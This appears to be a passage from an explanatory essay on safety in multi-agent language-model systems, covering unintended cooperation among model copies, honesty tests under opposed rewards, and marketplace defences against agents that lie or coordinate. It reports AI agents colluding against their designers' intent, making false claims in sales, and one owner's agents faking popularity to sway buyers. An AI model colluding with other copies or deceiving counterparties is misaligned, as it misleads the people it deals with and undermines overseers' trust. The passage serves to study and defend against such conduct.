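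A likely failure in language-model agents is cooperation that the designer didn't intend. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, cite recent incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated during training runs, often in ways that reduced an individual copy's chance of success. They argue that this could have several causes. A copy that values its group for its own sake should keep cooperating when another copy's reward is opposed to its own, whereas a copy that cooperates only because the two have the same goals should stop.

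A designer can give two copies of a model opposed rewards and check whether their messages to each other remain true. The designer can then replace one copy with a different model while keeping the payoffs the same. If honesty falls, the identity of the listener may matter, but the first model might also expect the replacement to be less predictable or less likely to return a favour. For this reason, Perrault and Wilder recommend combining tests that rest on different assumptions. They also warn that changing how a task is framed can drastically change the behaviour of current models, so a result from one prompt shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

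### Agents of different owners

When agents bargain for different companies, individual reward is the realistic choice. The marketplace operator can still make dishonesty less profitable with certificates, penalties for false claims and reputations tied to owners. Instructions to be truthful offer less protection, because another owner can write a prompt that permits lying or train its agent to do whatever wins.

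Misstatements may then increase gradually without anyone deciding to lie, as they did in most of El and Zou's simulations. The marketplace should check a sample of claims after each update to an agent, and record both how many were false and how much was at stake, since an agent may lie only in the largest sales. The most direct measure is whether an agent's listeners do better than they would without its messages.

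An owner can also run many agents that seem to be independent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a seller whose agents bid and comment in an auction to make an item look popular. A buyer may then raise its estimate of the item's value although it has learned nothing new about the item. They propose that agents record the evidence behind each change of belief and reject changes that rest on weak evidence. They have not tested this design as a defence, but a marketplace can measure how many separate sources lie behind an apparent agreement, counting ten agents that repeat one seller's report as a single source.
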